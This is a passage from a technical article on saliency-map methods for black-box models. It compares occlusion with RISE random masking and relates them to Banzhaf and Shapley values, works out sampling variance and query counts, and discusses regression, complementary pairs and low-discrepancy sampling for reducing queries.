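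RISE could imitate occlusion in the limit as p approaches 1, but its raw map would become very faint, because it shows (1 − p) · D. At p = 0.9, a cell with a D of 0.8 is only 0.08 above the background. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) demonstrates this fading on a picture divided into a dog cell, a cat cell and an irrelevant cell. As p rises, the "dog" scores of the dog cell and the irrelevant cell move closer together.

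Sakowicz calls this effect "saliency misattribution", where an irrelevant cell gets credit because it is often visible together with a relevant one. According to the thesis, the effect shrinks as the number of masks grows. More masks do reduce the effect of chance pairings, but the factor (1 − p) is part of the target quantity and would remain with unlimited masks.

The value of p also affects maps of real photographs. In Sakowicz's maps of a bull mastiff, the dog's eyes and snout have low scores at high p but aren't excluded at low p. These features raise the classifier's probabilities for "Shih-Tzu" and "Pug", which lowers the probability of "bull mastiff". Sakowicz concludes that a high p overstates features that are distinctive of the class and makes the map worse. Another reading is that the map at high p measures something narrower. When most of the dog is visible, the scores may reflect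 how well each feature distinguishes its breed from others, and a short face is evidence for the wrong breed.

Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells, but the evidence is thin because the main exploration of settings used only two images. The fraction of cells kept, p, also understates how much of the picture the model can use, because RISE's interpolated masks dim many pixels without hiding them. In a separate test, Sakowicz darkened 50 photographs uniformly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to restore the correct class to first place in 90% of cases.

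### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists studied the same averages long before saliency maps existed. A cooperative game assigns a value to every group of players, and game theorists study how much of that value each player deserves. Here the players are cells, and the value of a group is the model's output when only those cells are visible. A player's marginal contribution to a group is the change in value when the player joins.

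The Banzhaf value is a player's average marginal contribution over all groups of the other players, with every group counted equally. At p = 0.5 every mask is equally likely, so D is exactly the Banzhaf value. For any other p, D is a weighted Banzhaf value. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) defines this family by a single parameter p between 0 and 1, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) interprets the weighted value as a player's expected marginal contribution to a random group.

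Covert and colleagues noticed that RISE is connected to the Banzhaf value but, unlike the Banzhaf value, disregards the average output without the feature. At p = 0.5, the raw RISE score still ranks the cells of a heat map in the same order as the Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value averages a player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) explains that this gives equal weight to each group size, whereas the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each group. Most groups are medium-sized, so the two sets of weights differ greatly.

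On a 7-by-7 grid, there are 48 cells besides the one being scored. Under Banzhaf weights, about 97% of the weight falls on cases where 17 to 31 of them are visible. Occlusion measures the case where all 48 are visible, which has a Banzhaf weight of 1 in 2^48 (about 1 in 281 trillion) and a Shapley weight of 1 in 49.

The dial connects the two values. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) shows that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1. For the model in which any one of k cells is enough, this gives:

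∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(k−1) dp = 1/k

The integral of p^(k−1) is also 1/k, so each of three cells gets 1/3 in both models. The Shapley value therefore doesn't distinguish interchangeable cells from indispensable ones either. Each D must come from masks that share one value of p. If a program pooled masks drawn at different values, the other cells would be more likely to be visible when a given cell was visible, and the difference in average output would no longer isolate that cell's effect.

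Unlike Banzhaf values and occlusion scores, Shapley values satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores of all cells sum to the output for the full picture minus the output for the fully hidden one. In both three-cell models this difference is 1, but the Banzhaf values sum to 0.75. The occlusion scores sum to 3 when the model needs every cell and to 0 when any one cell is enough.

The Banzhaf value has a different property, called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. Joining two cells of a saliency map therefore adds their scores at p = 0.5. If any one of three cells is enough, joining two of them gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the formula for k = 2. Occlusion lacks this property, since it scores two interchangeable cells at 0 each and the pair at 1.

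Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, mainly because it satisfies efficiency, but they acknowledge that which property is better may depend on the use. Efficiency is useful for saying what share of a prediction came from each region, but it matters much less for a heat map in which people only look for the brightest area.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single group, and say it is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. But independence isn't enough, because the model also has to combine the cells additively, or at least in a way that makes the expected occlusion score equal the Shapley value. For example, if any one of three cells is enough to produce the model's full output, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and an occlusion score of 0, even if their contents are statistically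 independent.

### Duplicates, large objects and small ones

A photograph with several objects of the same class can come close to the any-one-is-enough model. If a classifier recognizes either of two goldfish, covering one barely changes its score, and an occlusion map may leave both pale. Sakowicz counted the labeled objects in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing classifiers, and found that 24% contain two or more objects of the same class and about 5% contain at least five. With five interchangeable objects, each in its own cell, D at p = 0.5 is only about 0.06, so random masking may also work poorly.

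When a single object is larger than the patch, the parts left visible can also be enough for the model to recognize it. Hiding a dog's ear or part of its face may have no effect while the rest of the dog is visible. In ImageNet images with one labeled object, the box around the object covers 49% of the picture on average, about six times the area of the patch that Petsiuk's team used for occlusion.

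The methods can disagree in a slightly richer model. Suppose an object fills 24 of the 49 cells, and the classifier recognizes it whenever at least 12 of them are visible. A patch that covers four cells leaves at least 20 of the object's cells visible, so occlusion gives a score of 0 everywhere. In random masking, revealing one of the object's cells changes the output when exactly 11 of the other 23 are visible. At p = 0.5 this has a probability of 0.16, so D is 0.16 for every cell of the object and 0 for the background.

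But if the classifier needs 20 of the 24 cells, D at p = 0.5 drops to about 0.001, because random masks almost never leave enough of the object visible. At p = 0.8, D is 0.20. In this model, D is largest when p is close to the share of the object that the classifier needs, and nobody knows that share in advance.

With small objects, the results depend on where the cell boundaries fall. If one cell contains the only relevant object, the methods agree because both give that cell the full effect, though they also give the background inside it the same score as the object. If the cell contains two small duplicates, occlusion hides both at once and finds an effect that it would miss with a finer grid.

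A boundary that cuts through an object can produce the case where all the parts are needed. Sakowicz calls this "feature slicing" and tested it with hand-placed, irregular cells on a photograph of goldfish. At first, each fish had its own cell. Adding a boundary through the highest-scoring fish lowered its score and left another fish with the highest score. After a boundary was added through that second fish, a piece of the first fish scored highest.

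The test kept each cell with a probability of only 0.125, which makes slicing a severe problem. If the classifier needs both halves of a cut object, each half has a D of 0.125, compared with 1 for the intact object. Occlusion would still give each half the full effect. RISE's random shifts reduce the problem, but not for objects too large to fit in a single cell.

### Which target is the better explanation?

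The argument for occlusion is that it stays close to the input being explained. Covert and colleagues relate all removal-based explanations to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two situations that differ in only one respect. Occlusion fits this description most directly. Its score is also easy to interpret, because it measures how much the output would fall if a given region were replaced.

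Systematic occlusion is too narrow a test when the evidence is redundant, because it hides only one region at a time. A user who sees a blank occlusion map for an image of two goldfish may conclude that the classifier ignores both, even though hiding both would ruin the prediction. Random masking sometimes hides one fish while leaving the other visible, which reveals that both matter. However, its scores depend on p and average over many situations, most of which the user never asked about.

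A more serious objection to random masking is that the model never saw such heavily masked images in training. Summarizing the evaluation literature, Sarpong and Commey report Hooker and colleagues' argument that the output may drop because the input is unnatural, not because the missing part is important. Few training photographs contain gray squares, so occlusion has the same problem, but to a lesser degree. A 64-by-64 patch hides the area of four cells out of 49. At p = 0.5, only about one random mask in 2.4 billion hides four cells or fewer.

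Training the model on masked inputs could make them familiar to it, but someone with only black-box access can't retrain it. The choice of replacement value can sometimes be defended. Covert and colleagues show that replacing a hidden feature with its average value gives the same output as averaging the model's output over the values the feature could plausibly have had, provided that the features are independent and the model is linear. They add that these assumptions rarely hold. A linear model is also additive in the mask, so the two methods would agree on it. If they disagree by more than sampling noise, the model isn't linear and this defense doesn't apply.

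Occlusion is suited to showing what would happen if one region of a picture changed. Random masking is more useful for finding all the evidence a model can use, including backup evidence, if the model's responses to half-hidden pictures are believable. How believable they are has to be tested by experiment, because the derivations can't show it.

When occlusion and random masking use the same cells, replacement value and output, the occlusion score and the random-masking score D must agree on an additive model. A gap larger than the sampling noise therefore shows that the cells interact, which neither map shows alone. If D is higher than the occlusion score, the cell matters more when other parts are missing, which suggests that the model can use those parts in its place. If D is lower, the cell's effect depends on other parts being visible. This case is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's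 argument that when two methods make different choices, including which perturbed inputs they use, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model.

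## How noisy is random masking, and how many queries does each method need?

Testing for interacting cells by looking for a gap between the two maps requires knowing how large the sampling noise is. For binary masks, a short calculation gives its size.

### The variance of a RISE score

RISE adds up f(M_k) · M_k(i) over N random masks and divides by pN. This is the same as averaging N terms, one for each mask:

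Y_k = f(M_k) · M_k(i) / p

A mask that hides cell i contributes 0, and a mask that keeps it contributes f / p. Let μ be the target, E[f | kept]. The variance of one term follows in three steps:

1. The mean of Y is p · μ / p = μ, so the estimate is unbiased.
2. The mean of Y² is p · E[f² | kept] / p², or E[f² | kept] / p.
3. The variance of Y is its mean square minus its squared mean.

The masks are independent, so averaging N terms divides the variance by N:

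Var(score) = (E[f² | kept] / p − μ²) / N

In the four-cell picture, the outputs with the dog's face visible are 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.8 and their mean square is 0.67. At p = 0.5, the variance per mask is 0.67 / 0.5 − 0.64 = 0.70. With 8,000 masks, the standard deviation is √(0.70 / 8,000), or about 0.009.

Since E[f² | kept] equals Var(f | kept) + μ², the formula splits into two parts:

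Var(score) = [Var(f | kept) / p + μ² · (1 − p) / p] / N

The first part of the variance arises because the output changes with the other visible cells. For the face, it is 0.06. The second part, 0.64, arises because the number of masks that keep the face varies by chance, while RISE divides by the expected number instead of the actual one. This second part makes up about 90% of the variance.

Dividing by the number of masks that actually kept the cell removes this part. The score is then an ordinary average of about pN outputs, so its variance is about Var(f | kept) / (pN). For the face, that is 0.06 / N, and the standard deviation with 8,000 masks falls to 0.003. The original formula would need almost 12 times as many masks to reach the same standard deviation.

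If a model ignores its input and always returns 0.6, dividing by the actual count gives every cell a score of exactly 0.6. RISE's formula instead gives cells slightly different scores, depending on how often each was visible. A plotting program that stretches these scores over the full color range makes the random differences look like a pattern.

Interpolated masks reduce the variance from uneven coverage but don't remove it. If the model's output is constant, bilinear interpolation with a random shift of up to one cell reduces this variance to 4/9 of its value for binary masks.

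If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the variance per binary mask is at most 1. The standard deviation of any score is therefore at most 0.016 with 4,000 masks and 0.011 with 8,000. The variance is highest when the model always returns 1, so scores are noisiest when the model is confident and masking barely affects its output.

Whether 0.011 is small depends on the map. Hatakeyama and colleagues reported one map whose scores ran only from 0.016 to 0.023. For a score of 0.02, the standard deviation with 8,000 binary masks could range from 0.0002, if all the outputs were about 0.02, to 0.0022, if most were 0 and a few were close to 1.

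### Subtracting the average output first

Another remedy is to subtract a constant c from every output before weighting the masks. Each expected score then drops by c, so the expected ranking stays the same. The variance becomes:

Var(score) = [Var(f | kept) / p + (μ − c)² · (1 − p) / p] / N

The natural choice for c is the average output over all masks, because most cells score close to it. In the four-cell picture this is 0.6. The table gives the variance per mask at p = 0.5:

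| Cell | Target μ | RISE formula | Average output subtracted | Divided by actual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Each paw | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In practice, the program uses the average output of the masks it has drawn. This multiplies every expected difference from the average by 1 − 1/N, so it doesn't change the expected ranking either.

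For a heat map, the noise in the difference between two cells matters more than the noise in either score. The face's expected score is 0.1 higher than the first paw's. The variance of the measured difference is 0.77 / N under the RISE formula, and subtracting the average output reduces it to 0.05 / N. The expected difference is therefore twice the standard deviation at about 308 masks with the RISE formula and about 20 with the subtraction.

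Hatakeyama's correction, in its simplest form, subtracts the average output from the finished scores, so it leaves the noise in the ranking unchanged. Subtracting the average from each output before the weighting takes more away from cells that happened to be visible more often, which cancels the advantage they gained by chance.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, needed such a correction to apply random masking to Aurora, a weather forecasting model. They subtract the average output from each output and the average mask value from each mask value, then compute a regression slope for each cell. For binary masks, this slope equals an estimate of D that uses the actual count to compute each of the two averages.

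The offset can be large for a temperature forecast. If the forecast is 250 kelvin, using 1,024 binary masks at p = 0.5 would give each RISE score a standard deviation of 250 / √1,024, or about 8 kelvin, from uneven coverage alone. Noise of that size would have hidden the change of only about 0.5 that Koprolin and colleagues found in one North Atlantic temperature forecast when they replaced the selected input fields with smoothed copies. Q-values around 50, like those of the Pac-Man agent, create the same problem on a smaller scale.

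### How many masks are enough?

In all of these formulas the standard deviation falls as 1/√N, but this rate alone doesn't determine how many masks are enough. To find that number, a researcher needs either an estimate of the variance or a bound that holds for any model.

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, prove such a bound. RELAX adapts random masking to networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, instead of a class score. Its f is the similarity between the representations of the masked and the complete image, on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimated score is less than t away from its target, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if:

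N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to stray far from its expected value when no single random input can change it much. Here, changing one mask moves the average by at most 1/N.

Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and say this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But their formula gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and an error of 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks.

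RISE needs more masks than RELAX because it divides by p, a step RELAX leaves out. At p = 0.5, this division doubles every error, so the same guarantee takes four times as many masks, about 106,000. The bound covers only one pixel at a time. A guarantee for all 49 cells at once takes about 1.7 times as many masks, and a guarantee for all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image takes about three times as many.

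These numbers are pessimistic because the bound must hold for the worst possible model. With 8,000 masks, the bound limits the error of a RISE score to 0.036 with probability 0.99. For the dog's face, the calculated variance implies an error of at most about 0.024 at the same probability, or 0.007 when dividing by the actual count.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also measured the error on ten photographs, using ten runs of 10,000 masks to approximate the target, and found it much lower than the bound. They attribute the gap to the assumption that the similarity can fall to 0, which hardly ever happens because the masks always leave something visible. But a mask that hides the pixel contributes 0 whatever the similarity, so the range of possible terms does start at 0. A better explanation is that they compared an average error on ordinary images with a limit meant to hold almost always.

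The same misunderstanding affects a later bound. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) multiply the required number of masks by the range of the similarities, which reduces it. They masked 1,000 photographs in 1,000 ways each and found similarities from 0.5 to 0.84. For an error of 0.035 and a probability of 0.95, they state that 1,258 masks are needed, but their printed formula gives about 510.

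A corrected calculation uses the range from 0 to 0.84 and squares it, as McDiarmid's inequality requires, which gives about 1,060 masks. The paper uses about 1,000 masks and accepts an error of 0.04. The corrected bound requires about 810 masks for that error, so 1,000 is enough as long as no new image produces a similarity above 0.84.

Most users don't need a bound, because they can estimate the noise from the masks they have already run, with no extra queries. When dividing by the actual count, they can divide the standard deviation of the outputs for the masks that kept a cell by the square root of the number of those masks. For the face, that is 0.17 / √4,000, or about 0.003.

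Even a small standard deviation leaves visible speckle on a map with many cells. If 49 irrelevant cells had independent noise, the highest would on average score about 2.2 standard deviations above the background. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, especially for objects of varying sizes, and attribute this to sampling. Their appendix includes maps that still show background noise after thousands of masks.

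They also give standard deviations over three independent runs, but only for averages over whole datasets. The deletion score measures how quickly the class probability falls as the most salient pixels are removed. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average deletion score varied by only 0.0005. Such an average can be very stable even when individual maps change from run to run.

### Comparing two independent maps

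The most direct test of noise is to draw a second batch of masks and see whether the map comes out the same. Koprolin and colleagues did this for Aurora with a grid of 18 by 36 cells covering the globe. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale and offset and 0 for maps with no linear relationship. The correlation averaged about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

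The 1/N rule explains both figures. Let V be the variance of the true scores across the map, and σ²/N the variance of the noise. The expected correlation between two independent maps is roughly:

r = V / (V + σ²/N) = N / (N + K), where K = σ²/V

A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives K ≈ 480. With this K, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks, as observed. It also predicts that reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks, and reaching 0.95 about 9,200. These two mask counts are extrapolations from a few test cases on one model.

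Koprolin and colleagues also report "self-correlation", which looks much more reassuring, rising from about 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. The numbers fit a comparison between each intermediate map and the final map from the same batch, for which the formula predicts 0.30 at 32 masks. At 1,024 masks, that would compare the final map with itself and give 1.00 however noisy the map was. A map that has stopped changing much may still differ from one made with fresh masks.

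An additive model helps explain the size of K. At p = 0.5, each of the other cells is visible half of the time and adds w²/4 to the variance of the output. The score D is the difference between two averages, each over about N/2 masks, so its variance is:

Var(D) ≈ (sum of w² over the other cells) / N

If the weights of the d cells average about zero, their variance across the map is roughly the sum of w² divided by d. K is then close to d, and the correlation between two maps is about N / (N + d). On the Aurora grid, d is 648, which is in the same range as the 480 estimated from the correlations. An exact match would be surprising, because the masks there are interpolated and a weather model isn't additive.

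As a rule of thumb, two independent maps reach a correlation of 0.9 when the number of masks is about nine times the number of cells. A 7-by-7 grid needs about 440 masks for this. With 8,000 masks, the predicted correlation is 0.99. The rule assumes that the program has removed the average output. RISE's own formula can need several times as many masks.

RELAX also produces an "uncertainty" map, which shows how much the similarities vary from mask to mask, not how much sampling noise there is. Using more masks gives a more precise estimate of this spread but doesn't shrink it. *REPEAT* also objects that the spread doesn't show whether a pixel is reliably important. If scores above 2 count as important, a pixel scoring 5.6 ± 1.2 clearly passes, as does one scoring 5.6 ± 0.1, even though the first score is much less certain.

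REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with fresh masks and counts how often each pixel passes, meaning it scores above the map's average. This is a sensible use of repeated runs, but the published formula weakens it by multiplying each pass by the pixel's score as a fraction of the map's highest score. A pixel that passes all ten times with half the highest score gets a value of 0.5, which the formula treats as maximum uncertainty. Using the count alone would avoid this.

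### Occlusion repeats exactly, which can mislead

Repeating systematic occlusion on a deterministic model can't show how much the map depends on patch size, stride and grid position.

For example, suppose an object is four pixels wide, and hiding all of it lowers the model's output by 0.6, but hiding either half alone has no effect. With a four-pixel patch and a stride of four, the measured drop is 0.6 if a patch lines up with the object. If the grid starts two pixels further along, each patch hides at most half of the object and every drop is 0. Neither map has any sampling noise.

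Patch size can also have a large effect. In the tuning experiments of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, enlarging the patch from one pixel to two lowered occlusion's combined faithfulness score from 6.76 to 2.33. Running occlusion with several grid positions and patch sizes is therefore a better check than repeating the same run.

### When the model's output is random too

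Some models return different answers to the same input. A game engine may use a randomized search, or a user may estimate a probability from a few sampled answers. Let s² be the variance of this output noise per query. The noise makes occlusion's estimates noisy too, and a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of queries, N.

Occlusion of d regions uses d + 1 different images, including the untouched one. If each gets an equal share of the queries, the average output for an image has a variance of (d + 1)s²/N. Each score is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is:

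2(d + 1)s² / N

Random masking at p = 0.5 uses every query for every cell. About half of the masks keep a given cell and half hide it, so each of the two averages in D has an output-noise variance of 2s²/N. In an additive model, the total is:

4s² / N + (sum of w² over the other cells) / N

With 49 regions, output noise contributes 100s²/N to the variance of an occlusion score and 4s²/N to that of a random-masking score, which is 25 times less. Weighing designs in statistics use the same idea. Weighing several objects together in different combinations gives more precise individual weights than weighing each object alone.

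The second term arises because random masking also varies the other cells. Random masking has the lower variance only if the squared weights of those cells add up to less than 2(d − 1)s². This means that their typical effect (the root mean square of their weights) must be below about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the output noise.

To see this in numbers, suppose 10 of 49 cells have a weight of 0.08 each and the rest have none. With 5,000 queries, occlusion can run each of its 50 images 100 times. For one of the relevant cells, the standard deviations are:

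| Output noise s | Occlusion | Random masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.0141 | 0.0044 |

The methods break even at s ≈ 0.024, so there is reason to switch from occlusion to random masking if a model's outputs vary by 0.1, but not if its probabilities vary only in the third decimal place.

Occlusion has a lower variance if the untouched image gets more queries than each occluded image, instead of an equal share, because every score uses it. Running it √d times as often as each occluded image lowers the variance to (1 + √d)²s²/N, which is 64s²/N for 49 regions. A ranking doesn't depend on the untouched image. Comparing two regions then has an output-noise variance of 98s²/N for occlusion and 8s²/N for random masking, which is about 12 times lower.

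This advantage also depends on the keep probability p. The output noise in D has variance s² / [p(1 − p)N]. The factor 1 / [p(1 − p)] has its minimum of 4 at p = 0.5 and rises to about 11 at p = 0.9, because few masks then hide any given cell. Choosing a high p to bring the target closer to occlusion therefore gives up much of the advantage.

### Counting queries

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion on 224-by-224 images. Occlusion placed its patch at 21 positions along each side, so it needed 441 queries for the masked images and one for the original. RISE used 4,000 to 8,000 masks, which took 9 to 18 times as many queries. Petsiuk and colleagues describe RISE as computationally heavy.

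Finer strides quickly reverse the order:

| Stride, 64-pixel patch | Positions per side | Masked images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 441 |
| 4 | 41 | 1,681 |
| 2 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 1 | 161 | 25,921 |

At a stride of 4, occlusion still needs fewer queries than RISE with 4,000 masks. At a stride of 2, it needs a number between the two RISE settings, and at a stride of 1, it needs more than three times as many as the larger setting. But the 64-pixel patch blurs the map at any stride, so most of these extra queries only make the map smoother.

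For agents, the number of queries per frame is multiplied by the number of frames. Greydanus and colleagues blurred an 80-by-80 frame around every fifth pixel in each direction, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames. One network produced both the action probabilities and the state value, so the same 256 queries yielded a map for each. A game of 2,000 frames, the length they used for their videos, takes 512,000 queries with this method, while random masking with 8,000 masks per frame would take 16 million.

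Their agents also have a memory that carries information from frame to frame, and the method alters only the current frame. A program that can save and restore the memory runs one step of the network per query. An outsider who can't do this would have to replay all the earlier frames for each altered one, so late frames would take far more computation than early ones.

Each query takes more computation with a larger model. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review methods for pathology, where a scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They name the thousands of runs per slide as a main practical obstacle to RISE-style methods. Koprolin and colleagues left random masking out of their analysis of longer forecasts. Aurora predicts six hours at a time, so explaining a forecast 30 hours ahead with 1,024 masks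 takes 5,120 model runs for each weather variable.

### Measured times, and which method is cheaper

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* gives run times for both methods on the same graphics card, averaged over ten game states. The frames are 84 by 84 pixels. The query counts for occlusion in this table assume that the patches don't overlap:

| Method | Setting | Queries | Seconds per map |
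|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2-pixel patch | 1,764 | 2.80 |
| Occlusion | 1-pixel patch | 7,056 | 10.94 |
| RISE | 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.54 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | 3,000 | about 5 |

All four settings take between 1.5 and 1.7 milliseconds per query, so the number of queries accounts for nearly all of the difference in time. Neither method adds noticeable overhead, but the choice of replacement can. The blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues took 5.79 seconds with a radius of 2 and 22.84 seconds with a radius of 1, about twice as long as occlusion with the same spacing.

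The RISE map that took 1.54 seconds used an 8-by-8 grid, with cells more than ten pixels wide. Occlusion on the same grid would need 65 queries, or about a tenth of a second. On this evidence, RISE with 1,000 masks looks faster only when occlusion uses patches one or two pixels wide, and the RISE map is then much coarser. Patches three pixels wide would need 784 queries.

The user chooses how many random masks to use, whereas occlusion needs one query for every patch position. RISE can therefore produce a map at any resolution with any number of queries. Stopping it early gives a complete but noisier map, while stopping occlusion early leaves part of the map blank. This flexibility is useful for a quick look, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for a dependable map.

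When both methods use the same grid of d non-overlapping cells and the model is deterministic, occlusion needs d + 1 queries for an exact map. Random masking needs about 9d queries for a correlation of 0.9 between independent maps and 19d for 0.95, according to the rule of thumb for additive models. Occlusion therefore needs roughly 10 to 20 times fewer queries at every resolution, although its exact map may miss redundant evidence that random masking would find. Random masking needs fewer queries only when the model's output is noisy enough or the user will accept a coarser grid. With 1,000 masks on a grid of single pixels, RISE would finish an Atari frame about seven times faster than occlusion, but two independent RISE maps would have a correlation of only about 0.12.

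## How can the number of queries be reduced?

Random masking needs about nine queries per cell before two independent maps correlate at 0.9, while occlusion needs about one. Plain averaging causes part of this gap. In the four-mask sample of the dog picture, the grass never appeared together with the face, so the grass's average came out too low. The program had a record of which cells each mask showed, but a plain average can't use it to correct for the face's absence.

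### Fitting all the cells at once

Linear regression can. It looks for the coefficients that bring this formula as close as possible to the recorded outputs:

f ≈ b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b_d·m_d

The score of cell i is the coefficient bᵢ. If the masks keep each cell independently with probability p, bᵢ estimates the same quantity as D, but with less noise. Koprolin and colleagues also used regression slopes for their weather maps, but they fitted each cell separately, which leaves the effects of all the other cells in the noise.

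In an additive model the formula is exact, and d + 1 suitable masks recover every weight. For a 7-by-7 grid that means 50 queries, the same as occlusion. For real models, any linear formula leaves some error. At p = 0.5, with many more masks than cells, the variance of a coefficient is 4/N times the variance of this error. In the four-cell picture, the best linear fit accounts for 0.06 of the output's total variance of 0.07. Regression then needs a third as many masks as averaging for the face and a seventh as many for the grass.

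The saving disappears on very fine grids. An Atari frame has 7,056 pixels, so with one cell per pixel the fit needs more than 7,000 masks to have a unique solution. Shrinking the coefficients toward zero can produce an answer with fewer masks, but it adds bias.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Two of the best-known explanation methods are regressions of this kind with unequal weights on the masks. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses superpixels as its cells. These are irregular patches of similar neighboring pixels, and Hatakeyama and colleagues note that the explanation can change with the way a program divides the image into them. LIME gives more weight to masks that stay close to the original image:

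weight = exp(−distance² / σ²)

The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls. If the distance is the Euclidean distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, its square is the number of hidden cells, so each additional hidden cell multiplies the weight by e^(−1/σ²). For masks drawn at p = 0.5, this weighting gives the same target as a keep probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), or 0.73 when σ is 1. Choosing LIME's width is therefore nearly equivalent to choosing the keep probability. The match is only approximate in practice, because LIME implementations can use other distances and LIME favors explanations with few nonzero coefficients.

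Drawing masks directly at 0.73 would need far fewer queries than drawing them at 0.5 and weighting them. With weighting, on a grid of 49 cells with σ = 1, the few masks that hid the fewest cells would dominate the fit, and the remaining queries would have almost no effect on it.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses weights that depend on the number s of visible cells:

weight = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

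C(d, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s of the d cells. The weight is infinite for the complete picture and for the fully hidden one, so the fit must match both outputs exactly, and the scores add up to the difference between them. When the fit includes every mask, the coefficients are the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence among the known links between attribution methods. In the four-cell picture, the coefficients are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the same as D.

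These weights favor masks that show or hide very few cells. If a program draws masks for a 49-cell grid in proportion to the weights, 23% of the draws show only one cell or hide only one. Systematic occlusion uses the masks that hide one cell.

### Complementary pairs

A program can also save queries by choosing masks that balance each other. A complementary pair consists of a mask and its opposite, which shows exactly the cells that the first one hides. Here are four such pairs for the dog picture:

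| Visible in the first mask | Output | Output of the opposite mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Face and first paw | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Face and second paw | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Face and grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

To score a cell, add the difference if the first mask shows the cell, subtract it if the opposite mask does, and divide the total by 4:

- Face: (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.4
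- First paw: (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0) / 4 = 0.2
- Second paw: (0.8 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 0) / 4 = 0.2
- Grass: (0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0

Eight queries give the exact values of D, which previously took all sixteen masks. This works because an interaction between two cells depends on whether they are in the same state, visible or hidden. Switching both cells doesn't change this, so the subtraction removes the interaction. Interactions among three cells would remain, but this model has none.

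These four pairs are also balanced against each other. Any two cells are in the same state in two of the pairs and in opposite states in the other two, as in a good weighing design. Random pairs lack this property, and with plain averaging they can do harm. The table gives the variance of D, multiplied by the number of masks:

| Cell | Averaging, independent masks | Averaging, random pairs | Regression, independent masks | Regression, random pairs |
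|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Each paw | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |

Random pairs make the averages noisier because the same error enters twice. If the grass happens to be visible with the face, the averages credit the grass with both the high output of that mask and the low output of the opposite one. Regression attributes both effects to the face. Subtracting the paired outputs leaves nothing nonlinear in this model, so regression is exact once it has four suitable pairs. This exactness depends on the lack of three-way interactions, and a real classifier would leave some noise.

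Pairing each mask with its opposite works well at p = 0.5, because both masks then follow the same distribution. At p = 0.8, the opposite mask follows the distribution for p = 0.2. Pairing also suits KernelSHAP, which gives a mask and its opposite the same weight.

### Spreading masks more evenly

Low-discrepancy sequences replace random numbers with a fixed series of points that covers the range of possibilities more evenly. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) used such a sequence to set the brightness of each cell anywhere between hidden and fully visible. Averages over these points can converge with fewer queries than averages over random points if the model's output varies smoothly enough with the mask.

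Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, credits the sequences with halving the computing time compared with earlier methods. The published experiments don't isolate that effect, because the new method also used a different statistic and a different grid. The new method ran 3,936 queries, compared with 8,000 for RISE, which by itself explains the halving. It also started from only 32 points, too few to cover evenly, in any strong sense, a space with 121 dimensions (one for each cell of an 11-by-11 grid).

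Latin hypercube sampling is a simpler alternative. It divides each cell's range of values into as many slots as there are masks and draws one value from each slot. Thresholding these values at p = 0.5 makes each cell visible in half of the masks. This removes the noise from uneven coverage, but two cells can still be visible together too often.

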